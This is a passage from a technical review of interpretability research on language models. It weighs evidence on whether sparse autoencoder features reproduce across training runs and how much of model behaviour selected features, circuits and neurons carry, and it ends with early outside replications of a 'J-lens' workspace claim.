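Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They also paired the latents of two runs, but then averaged the absolute cosine between the decoder directions over all pairs. For TopK autoencoders on language model activations, the average was about 0.80.

Both results can be right, because a pair with a cosine of 0.68 counts as 0.68 in an average but as a failure under a threshold of 0.7. If 42 per cent of pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.68, the average would be 0.80. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match. Their comparison shows that the result depends on dictionary size as well, so neither number is a fixed property of sparse autoencoders.

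The two papers disagree about which type of autoencoder is more consistent. Song and colleagues created data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK autoencoders reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true directions, while standard ones with an L1 penalty reached 0.63. On real activations, Paulo and Belrose found that L1 autoencoders agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. Song and colleagues gave the TopK autoencoders the correct number of directions and the correct k, but nobody knows either number for a language model.

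Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent reappears in other runs. A latent counts as reappearing if the other run has a latent whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. The table compares several types of autoencoder on the same layer.

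| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 autoencoders are more consistent across training runs than the TopK autoencoders, but they explain less of the variance at a similar number of active latents. Their poorer fit does not account for all of the difference in consistency, because the L1 autoencoder with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as the TopK autoencoder with 32 and has many more stable latents.

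### Why some latents do not come back

The unstable latents in GPT-2 matter less than the stable ones. They are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable latents, and their descriptions more often mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

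The directions of the unstable latents are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and they occupy closely matching subspaces in different runs, so the unstable latents are not random noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 directions freely and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Eight directions were active at a time. Latents for the free directions reappeared in nearly every run, while those for directions in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

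The uniqueness theorems explain the difference. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee fails if two directions can be active together. The data still determine the plane, but different training runs find different directions within it. A single feature that occupies a plane or lies on a curve would have the same effect. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

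More training data helps only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching latents rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was close to the reference's much sooner, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents have settled.

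Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a run on a random fraction of the data converges to the same directions as a run on all of it, under four conditions. Both runs must minimise the same objective, there must be enough data to represent that objective accurately, training must reach the minimum, and the minimum must be unique apart from the order of the latents. More data directly helps only with the second condition. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to a failure of the third, because the loss has many local optima and runs may not reach a common minimum. The experiment with the plane suggests that the minimum is sometimes not unique.

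### The same dictionary with different codes

So far we have compared directions. An autoencoder also assigns each activation a list of weights, called its code, and most uses of autoencoders depend on which latents are active in that code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML, 2026) that a perfectly repeatable dictionary does not guarantee repeatable codes.

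Their proof constructs a dictionary with two interchangeable pairs of directions. In two dimensions it can consist of

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894).

The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, each with weight 1, and also the sum of the last two, each with weight 0.745. One encoder can use the first pair for every activation, and another can use the last pair. With the same decoder, the two encoders reconstruct activations identically but never activate the same latents. Activations outside the wedge between the last two directions need a negative weight when written with that pair, which the theorem allows.

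This is the same ambiguity as with the pentagon. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. In the constructed example, every direction lies in a subspace of only k dimensions, and trained autoencoders look very different.

To rule the problem out, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property, which demands that every small set of directions be nearly orthogonal. They take the active sets of two random inputs, combine them into one set S, and require only that these combined sets satisfy the property. This exempts larger sets of directions that no two inputs activate between them, but it does not exempt pairs. Any two features fall within some combined set, even if they never occur together, so the property still limits how much their directions can overlap. They measure the departure from orthogonality as

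R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λ_i − 1)²,

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of inner products between the directions in S. This equals the sum of a direction's squared inner products with the others in S, averaged over S. For speed, they do not combine two inputs in practice. They take the 2k latents with the largest readings on one input, since these are the most likely to interfere.

In their main theorem, Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders will have nearly the same directions and codes if both satisfy the relaxed property and reconstruct well enough. Each feature must also appear in two active sets that share nothing else, as in the argument about planes, and the weights within each active set must vary enough. After the paper was accepted, they checked the proof by computer, found that their original condition on the weights was too weak, and replaced it.

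Autoencoders are not yet accurate enough for the theorem to apply. With k = 40 and activations scaled to length 1, the bound allows a reconstruction error of at most about 0.7 per cent of the activation's length, even if the active directions are orthogonal. The autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M have squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, so a typical error is about 40 per cent of the activation's length. The theorem therefore does not certify any of these autoencoders, though it can suggest what to improve.

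It led them to make three changes to the TopK autoencoder:

- AbsTopK keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. Ordinary autoencoders often store a direction and its opposite as two latents, and such a pair has the highest possible coherence.
- A penalty on R(S) discourages overlap among the latents in S. AbsTopK with this penalty is the identifiable SAE, or iSAE.
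- A multistep encoder refines its estimate five times, because a single inner product per latent may be too crude to find the right code.

The table shows results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. The number of shared active latents is approximate, converted from the paper's overlap ratio. The code difference is the typical distance between two runs' codes, relative to the length of a code.

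| | Squared error | Average cosine between runs | Active latents shared, of 40 | Code difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 23 | 0.49 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 31 | 0.21 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 28 | 0.26 |
| iSAE, multistep | 0.148 | 0.80 | 22 | 0.30 |

The average cosine for TopK is close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues consider high consistency. Yet on a typical token, the two runs share only about 23 of the 40 active latents.

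On Pythia, neither version of the iSAE clearly achieves both the lower reconstruction error and the better stability that the paper's abstract reports for both. The one-step iSAE is more stable than TopK but reconstructs slightly worse. The multistep version reconstructs best, but its directions and active sets agree less than those of TopK, although its codes differ less in size. Allowing negative weights accounts for most of the improvement, and adding the penalty lowers agreement on all three measures. The penalty does reduce overlap as intended, lowering R(S) from 0.18 to 0.11, compared with about 0.10 for eighty random directions in 768 dimensions. Agreement on active latents also improved when a separate solver computed the codes from the learned dictionaries. So the penalty seems to make the dictionary easier to decode, but the autoencoder's own encoder does not seem to learn to exploit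 this.

On synthetic data with 4,096 independent random directions, the multistep version had an average cosine of 0.999 between runs and almost identical active sets. TopK's average cosine was only 0.61. However, the comparison favours AbsTopK because Nelson and colleagues gave about half of the true weights negative signs, which TopK can represent only by using a second latent for each feature.

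### When every run makes the same mistake

A training objective can also have a clear optimum that is wrong. Paulo and Belrose mention an example from David Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem absorption in 2024. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The correct code for "lion" activates both. An autoencoder can score better on its training objective if it adds the L direction to the "lion" latent and switches the L latent off for this word. It still reconstructs every word exactly as before, but it uses one active latent for "lion" instead of two. If the two feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors with weight 1, the sum of the weights for "lion" falls from 2 to 1.41.

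The L latent looks like a detector for words starting with L, but it does not fire on "lion", and its strongest examples would not reveal this exception. Absorption is possible because the L feature is active whenever "lion" is. Any two active sets that contain "lion" therefore share the L feature too, so the data lack the variety that the uniqueness theorems require. The training objective favors this mistake whichever random seed is used.

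More training data does not reliably prevent absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less absorption than the reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption gets worse with fewer active latents and with longer training. In their experiments, both changes also led autoencoders trained from different seeds to learn more similar features.

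Chanin and colleagues call another error hedging. It affects dictionaries that are too small for the number of correlated features. Suppose perpendicular features f1 and f2 both have weight 1 when active. On 80 per cent of the relevant inputs f1 appears alone, and on the other 20 per cent f2 accompanies it. If only one latent is available, turning it by an angle θ from f1 towards f2 gives an average squared error of

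0.8 sin²θ + 0.2 (1 − sin 2θ).

The error is 0.2 in the true direction, θ = 0, and reaches its minimum of 0.153 at about 13 degrees. The best latent therefore mixes in some of f2 in every run. A larger dictionary can give f2 its own latent, but it can also include specialised latents, such as one for "lion", that can absorb a general feature.

Chanin and colleagues have also studied how a wrongly set sparsity level can cause mixing even when there are enough latents. Suppose f1 appears alone on 40 per cent of inputs, f2 alone on 40 per cent, and both together on 20 per cent, and the autoencoder has two latents but k = 1. With the true directions, it drops one feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.2. It can lower the error to 0.117 by keeping one latent exact and turning the other 22.5 degrees towards it. Either latent can be the one that turns, so setting k to 1 also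 makes seeds disagree here. With k = 2, the true directions would give no error.

Setting k too high causes a different problem. If f1 and f2 never occur together but the autoencoder is allowed to use two latents on each input, g1 and g2 from the earlier example reconstruct every input as well as f1 and f2 do, so the true pair no longer has a lower reconstruction loss.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study errors that remain even when the learned directions are correct. They analyse a simplified autoencoder that uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding and has no biases or L1 penalty. If features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the true directions are an optimal solution, but the codes can be wrong. In one example, three features have weights 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point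 in opposite directions. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

No decoder could avoid this error, because the two opposite features had already partly cancelled in the activation. Cui and colleagues prove full and unique recovery only in the limit where features become extremely rare, so that almost no input has two active at once. Recovering the directions, at least, does not require features to be that rare. In the synthetic test by Song and colleagues, three of the 16 features were active on every input, and TopK still learned a dictionary close to the true one.

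### Repeatability as evidence

If two runs disagree, they cannot both have found the model's complete list of features. They may still have found different real features, or different directions in the same plane. Agreement does not show that the features are correct, since absorption and hedging can produce the same wrong latent every time. AbsTopK can also represent two unrelated features with one signed latent if the model stores them in opposite directions, as toy networks do. It might do so in every run, and someone who looked only at which latents are active could not tell the two features apart.

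Repeatability does rule out some errors. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written descriptions can still score well on such a model, but the share of stable latents collapsed. A latent that recurs on the trained model is therefore unlikely to be an accident of initialisation, and its repeatability probably depends on something the model learned.

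Comparing features across training runs is a useful check only if the runs are independent. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Matches between layers in that collection may therefore partly reflect the shared starting point. The J-lens has no random starting point, so two researchers who use the same model and prompts will compute the same vectors. Their agreement follows from the procedure and is not evidence that the model uses those vectors as features.

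## How much of the model's behaviour the selected features carry

A latent can recur in every training run and still have little effect on what the model writes. Researchers measure how much a set of features matters by intervening on the model in two ways. A sufficiency test keeps the chosen features and overwrites everything else, and a necessity test does the reverse. The removal of the ten strongest J-lens vectors was a necessity test.

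### Keeping a set and removing it

The usual way to overwrite a component is mean ablation, which sets it to its average value over the task's inputs. Setting it to zero is simpler, but can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. However, the average still contains whatever the inputs have in common. If all the inputs follow one sentence template, a set of features can pass a sufficiency test by carrying only what varies, such as whether the subject is plural. The averaged components elsewhere in the model can still supply the information that a verb should come next.

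Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turn both tests into numbers. Let m measure the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the incorrect one. Write m(M) for the intact model, m(C) for the model with only the set C left intact, and m(∅) for the model with everything overwritten. The faithfulness of C is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

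If these preferences are 3.0, 2.3 and 0.2, the faithfulness is 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. The necessity test applies the same formula to everything outside C. A result near zero means the rest of the model cannot do the task without C, so C counts as complete.

A set of features can pass the sufficiency test and fail the removal test, or the reverse. If either of two features is enough to produce the right verb, each passes the sufficiency test, but removing one changes nothing because the other remains. If the model needs both, removing either one destroys the behaviour, but neither is sufficient alone. Because faithfulness compares averages, a set can also score 1 when it doubles the model's preference on half the sentences and eliminates it on the other half.

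### Ranking features by their estimated effect

To choose the set, researchers rank features by their indirect effect on m. They run the model on "The teacher", overwrite one latent with its value from "The teachers", and measure how much the preference between "is" and "are" changes. With tens of thousands of latents at each of many locations, a separate run for every latent would take too long. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates the effect from a derivative:

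effect ≈ (∂m/∂a)(a′ − a),

where a is the latent's ordinary value and a′ its replacement. One backward pass provides the derivatives for all latents.

The estimate can be poor when m is not linear in a. Take m = a², with a = 1 and a′ = 0. The true effect is −1, but the derivative at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is −2. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over several values between a′ and a. With the ten values 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, it gives −0.9. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients because a single derivative underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

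Both estimates consider one feature at a time, so they can miss features that substitute for each other. For example, suppose m = min(1, a + b), where features a and b both equal 1. Setting either feature to zero leaves m at 1, so both get a score of zero, even though setting both to zero reduces m to zero. A sufficiency test would show that the selected set was missing something, but the ranking would not help identify the missing features.

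### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as the autoencoder's reconstruction plus its error. This sum equals the original activation, so the model's behaviour does not change. They could then treat every latent and every error at each token position as a node. A sparse feature circuit consists of the nodes with the largest estimated effects and the strongest connections between them.

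They tested such circuits on subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. For example, in "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb form on average, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. In a test of whether the circuits were necessary, overwriting a few of their nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term left in place. Doing the same with neurons required overwriting hundreds.

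These node counts make the circuits look smaller than they are, because each error term counts as one node but is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation it belongs to. The errors accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the activations' variance. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in attention and MLP layers did less damage. A few latents were therefore necessary for agreement, but latents alone were not sufficient. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier layers respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to choose the circuit.

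Their most detailed explanation covers less of the behaviour than the averages might suggest. It is a circuit for agreement across a relative clause, which they kept to a manageable 86 nodes, and its faithfulness is only 0.21. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause begins, and a third group promotes the matching verb form. This is a plausible account of how the model does the task.

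### Removing irrelevant features from a classifier

The same method gave a more practical result on a set of professional biographies. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Profession and gender matched perfectly in this training data, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either one.

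They found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's decisions. After reading examples of text that activated each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated language, and set them to zero. The table shows accuracy on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal.

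| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

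This is good evidence that the features carried the classifier's information about gender, because the researchers chose them by their apparent meaning, and removing them changed the classifier's behaviour as expected from that meaning. But the experiment used one dataset and a very small language model, and it tested a classifier trained on top of that model. A language model could rely on other features when it uses gender to predict text.

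### What a dictionary built from labels can do

When a set of latents performs badly, either the task has no good sparse description or the autoencoder has failed to find one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) separates these possibilities by using labels to build a dictionary. The paper studies GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to" with "Anna". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved.

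They described each prompt by three attributes, namely the repeated name, the other name and which of the two comes first. The direction for an attribute value v is

u_v = (average activation over prompts with value v) − (average over all prompts).

Each activation is then approximately the overall average plus three of these directions. Subtracting the "Anna" direction and adding the "Maria" direction changes "Anna" to "Maria" in the model's representation.

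Makelov and colleagues compared these edits with fully replacing the activations with those from a prompt with the new value. Both interventions gave the same answer more than 80 per cent of the time at every stage of the circuit they tested. This is a weak test for the repeated name, because the unedited model often gave the same answer too. For the other attributes, it shows that one direction per attribute value can carry nearly all the information needed for the task. The method depends on knowing the right attributes, and the simple averages work because the three attributes vary independently in these prompts.

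In an easier version of the test for sparse autoencoders, a greedy search chose which latents to remove and add for each prompt to bring the activation as close as possible to the target, regardless of what those latents seemed to mean. With autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts, up to six changes could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name the model should output. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, and some of those edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

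Makelov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random values. These did much worse than the ordinary task autoencoders, but about as well as those trained on web text. The comparison with the web-text autoencoders isn't quite fair, because they had to represent all kinds of text, while the frozen ones were trained on the task's prompts. The researchers also didn't tune their autoencoders thoroughly. Even so, these activations had a good sparse description, and the web-text autoencoders gave little control over them.

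An attention head late in the circuit uses both names, and removing either name's contribution changes the result by about the same amount. Yet the autoencoders consistently found latents for individual values of the non-repeated name but few for the repeated one, whose directions were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the longer directions, the autoencoders found more latents for the repeated name. This suggests that a subset of an autoencoder's latents can omit a feature that matters to the model because a slightly stronger one was present at the same location.

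### Probes restricted to a few units

Sparse probing is an older way to look for small sets of features. It trains a classifier to predict a property of the text from only a few units. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it to neurons. Their case studies included neurons that seem to respond to a single kind of context, and others in early layers that respond to several unrelated things. Such a probe does not show that the model uses those units.

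Probing can still test whether latents are useful units. If each latent stands for one concept, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data than one built on thousands of arbitrary coordinates. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

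Their comparison imitates a practitioner's choice of method. For each task, the researchers use validation data to select the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the full activation and a small neural network. They then add the latent-based probes to the list and check whether the selected method does better on new data. With plenty of training data, they selected a latent-based probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

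That result is unsurprising, because an autoencoder computes its latents from the activation and discards some of the information in it, so an ordinary probe with enough data can use everything in the latents and more. In harder, more informative tests, Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and randomly flipped up to half of the labels. Latents gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, although validation selected them for up to 40 tasks when data were scarce or unbalanced.

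Latent-based probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, such as by being in another language. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a probe for the phrase "living room" that used eight latents. One responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the probe's score on the altered text by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So some of the failures came from the choice of latents rather than the latents themselves.

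These results are evidence against autoencoders as a general tool for classification. They are weaker evidence about how the model works, because many of the labels, such as whether a headline reached the front page, may not correspond to any feature the model uses.

### Circuits of plain neurons

The large advantage of latents over neurons in the agreement circuits depended partly on what the researchers counted as a neuron. An MLP layer computes one value for each neuron, then mixes these values into an output vector that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of this output vector as the neurons. As with the residual stream, there is no reason to expect those coordinates to have individual meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the values before they are mixed, where each neuron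 has its own nonlinear function.

The agreement tests were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B, using integrated gradients to rank the units. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents.

A different ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. On the backward pass, it treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, Llama's neurons use the function x·σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88. RelP holds that value fixed, so it assigns the input a contribution of 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which equals the function's output. Multiplying the input by the ordinary derivative, 1.09, would give 2.18. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in these experiments. The approximation affects only the ranking, because Arora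 and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both sufficiency and necessity.

They then traced how the model answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with especially informative descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the strength of a single neuron, which responds to text about state capitals, could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. By contrast, changing the "state" group never altered the top answer.

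This finding weakens the case for a learned dictionary more than the case for a small set of directions. A layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the fixed directions its neurons write along can form a frame. A set of 200 neurons across layers selects a few directions from each of these frames. The frames are already part of the model, so researchers do not have to train anything to get them and have no reconstruction error to explain.

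But these circuits describe what MLP layers compute, and would need other units to describe what attention moves between tokens. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Latents might still be easier to understand, even if circuits built from them are no smaller. In the test with biographies, Marks and colleagues gave up on selecting neurons by hand because almost none were interpretable, but those neurons were also coordinates of output vectors. Nobody has settled how much of that difficulty would remain with the neurons that Arora and colleagues used.

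### The part that autoencoders fail to rebuild

A learned dictionary always leaves out part of the activation. The scaling law for dictionaries trained on GPT-4 activations suggested that about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however many latents researchers added. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

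They found that much of the autoencoders' error can be predicted from the activation. For each autoencoder, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance. The percentage was lower for autoencoders with larger dictionaries and for those with more active latents. A linear function of the activation predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70 to 95 per cent of its variation.

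Some of the error is predictable for a trivial reason: the reconstructions are about 10 per cent too short. If that were their only fault, the error would be 0.1 times the activation, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. But the predicted errors have a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activations, rather than 1, so shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation.

Features that the dictionary lacks would produce the observed pattern. Suppose the error is a sum of missing features with nearly perpendicular unit directions f_i, and that feature i has weight w_i, which is either 0 or a fixed value c_i. Its squared weight is then c_i w_i, and the inner product ⟨f_i, x⟩ is close to w_i. So

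‖error‖² ≈ ⟨c1 f1 + c2 f2 + …, x⟩,

which is linear in the activation x. Real weights vary, so the prediction would be good but not exact.

Engels and colleagues call the remainder, which the linear map cannot predict, nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, while the linear error shrank. New autoencoders trained separately on each part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54 per cent for the linear error, and the latents from the nonlinear error were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that larger dictionaries will recover less of the nonlinear error than of the linear error. A better encoder, gradient pursuit (the method used for the J-space), lowered the total unexplained variance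 by only 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

The model's predictions depend on both parts. Adding either one back to the reconstruction repaired the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. An earlier study had found that reconstruction errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up work traced this to an unsuitable comparison, since the gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. The error therefore seems to matter about as much as any other realistic change of its size, and researchers cannot dismiss it as noise.

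### Latents that are active much of the time

Autoencoders regularly learn latents that aren't sparse and are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Researchers have tried to eliminate these dense latents with extra penalties, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that the latents reflect something in the model.

After the subspace spanned by the dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B was removed from the activations, a new autoencoder trained on the remainder learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the span of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. This shows that whether training produces dense latents depends on the data. A stricter control would also match the variance removed, because an equal number of ordinary latents may account for much less of it.

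Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by multiplying the cosine between its encoder direction and another latent's by the cosine between their decoder directions, then taking the largest product over all other latents. For example, two cosines of −0.95 give a score of 0.90. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. This is probably because an autoencoder without negative weights needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

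Several kinds of dense latent have an identifiable role. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. Others, just before the output, promote tokens that start with a particular letter. At layer 25, another 40 per cent of the dense latents read partly from directions that have almost no direct effect on token scores. These directions can still affect the scores indirectly, because the model divides the whole activation by its size before computing them. A large component along such a direction therefore shrinks everything else and makes the model less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one of these directions, the model became more certain, and the effect mostly disappeared when they held the rescaling factor fixed.

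Another kind of latent, found in certain pairs in the middle layers, seems to mark whichever topic is current. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that each direction has one meaning. In one text, the two latents of a pair corresponded to facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another text the same two corresponded to health care and a press conference. When Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation usually shifted towards the topic that the latent had marked in that text. A language model judge found 2 to 5 per cent of continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. These latents might still have a single meaning too abstract for anyone to have recognised.

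Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some merely combine several sparse features. They also note that dense latents are active together so often that the autoencoder could use other directions in the same subspace equally well. If so, different training runs should agree on the subspace but not on the individual latents, by the previous section's argument about co-occurring features. The evidence for this is only indirect so far. Sun and colleagues found similar dense subspaces across neighbouring layers, which doesn't show whether they are also similar across random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found subspaces that were reproducible across seeds, but for latents that are rarely active.

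### Whether the dense part refutes the hypothesis

The strictest version of the sparse-sum hypothesis, in which a few rarely active features account for the whole activation apart from a little noise, does not survive these findings. A weaker version remains plausible. It writes the activation as

x = sparse sum + dense part + remainder,

where the dense part lies in a subspace with few dimensions.

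The dense part seems to take up few dimensions. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 21 latents for initial letters make up 20 per cent of the dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total. These span at most 105 of the stream's 2,304 dimensions, or less than 5 per cent, and fewer if many are opposite pairs. Layer 25 is one of the last two layers, where dense latents are more common than in the middle of the model. Their share of the variance could be much larger than their share of the dimensions, because in most layers one pair of dense latents lies close to the direction along which activations vary most.

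A dense part of this size limits the hypothesis but does not refute it. It also makes the sparse features harder to recover, because a direction that is nearly always active can interfere with their readings on nearly every token. A fixed bias can correct the average interference but not its variation. Estimating the dense part first and subtracting it would help. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense component to autoencoders for a similar reason.

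The nonlinear error is a more serious problem, because nobody has shown that it occupies a small subspace or explained what it contains. If it could carry a behaviour without the sparse features, even the weaker version would be false. The agreement experiments suggest it can't, since the model failed when a few latents were removed, even with all the errors intact. But the model also did badly when the errors in the residual stream were removed. Saying that some set of features is sufficient therefore means little without also saying whether the errors and the dense part stayed in place during the test.

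## Whether the token-linked subframe survives independent tests

Gurnee and colleagues ran nearly all the tests of the J-space described so far, mostly on models whose activations only Anthropic can inspect. Since July 2026, other researchers have tried to reproduce the results on open models. Their results are mixed, and some of their experiments could not have tested the claim.

### Nanda's review and replication

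Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, ran the first outside replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. He describes it in his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited.

Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory, where they store intermediate results during a single pass through the layers. He thinks the J-lens gives a useful approximation to it. He is less sure of the finer claims about its properties, and takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace.

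He would expect such a memory even without the J-lens. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him, including basketball, before it is clear which ones will be needed. Many later computations could use "basketball", and many other names could also retrieve it, so it is efficient to store the concept along the same direction every time. One of those later computations is outputting the word, so the average derivative for "basketball" should point in roughly the same direction as the stored concept.

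This argument predicts only a rough match. Many models split numbers into single digits, but an intermediate result of 22 probably has its own direction, which no single-token vector captures. Averaging derivatives over general text also adds noise. Nanda therefore expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He thinks inaccurate vectors will affect interventions more than readings, because removing one removes only part of the concept, and adding one also adds its error.

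He also considers a simpler explanation for the swaps in two-step questions. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might add a general "French" direction to a "capital city" direction and get Paris without first identifying France as the country. He rejects this explanation for Claude because swapping the countries worked much better in the middle layers than swapping the capitals.

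For the replication, Nanda's group computed a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 prompts of 128 tokens.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Reporting a swapped concept | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clear |
| Multilingual prompts | Reproduced for both reading and swapping |
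| Typos | Reproduced |
| Word association | Low scores, but counted as a success |
| Two-step questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

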